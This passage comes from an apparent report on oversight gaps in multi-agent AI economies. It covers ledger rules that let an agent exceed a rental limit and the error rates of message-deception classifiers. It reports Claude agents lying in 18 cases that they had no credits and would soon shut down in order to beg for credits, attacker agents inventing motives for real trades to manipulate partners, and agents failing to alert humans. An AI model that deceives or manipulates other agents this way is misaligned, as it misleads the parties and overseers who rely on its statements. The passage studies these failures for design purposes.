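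The organisations could loosen the admission rule so that one other organisation's approval is enough. Org C could then no longer paralyse the town alone, but Org B alone could approve Org C's crimes. Requiring more witnesses for a certificate log involves a similar trade-off.

### What a record of tool calls misses

A ban on a tool is easy to enforce, but a limit on a total is harder when nobody puts the entries in order. Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson (2026), in *CoordX Types*, explain that whether an entry passes a rule depends only on the entries it builds on, so two conflicting entries can both pass. Suppose agent E in the opening example has already rented 60 computers and signs two requests at once, for 40 more from B and 40 more from C. Both requests build on the entry for 60, so each appears to bring the total to 100. Both pass, and E ends up with 140.

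The record shows the conflict afterwards but doesn't prevent it. The rules also have no access to a clock, so for a daily limit to work, somebody would have to sign an entry saying the day is over. A central exchange avoids both problems by handling requests one at a time, but every agent has to trust it.

Harm done through words is even harder to prevent, because sending a message is a permitted action. The Claude agents that committed no crimes in Emergence World also produced the most confirmed deceptions of any version. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits, typically saying it had none and would soon shut down, when the ledger showed it had some. Anyone who compared the message with the ledger could catch the lie, but only after the message was sent.

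Automatic checks of messages also make errors. In a version of the town with several companies' models, Akkil and colleagues' AI classifier flagged 28 actions as deceptive, but the records confirmed only 12. Across the versions, some of the false alarms were truthful statements about real thefts and fires, so automatic penalties would have punished agents for reporting crimes.

Some lies don't contradict anything in the shared record. The most damaging attackers in Ng and Shen's market cited real trades from the public ledger and invented motives for them, for example that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. Their targets could confirm the trades but not disprove the motives. Together with many bogus offers, these messages reduced the honest agents' score by 13.3 per cent.

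A record of tool calls also can't show why an agent did nothing, for example why none of the OpenAI agents alerted a human.
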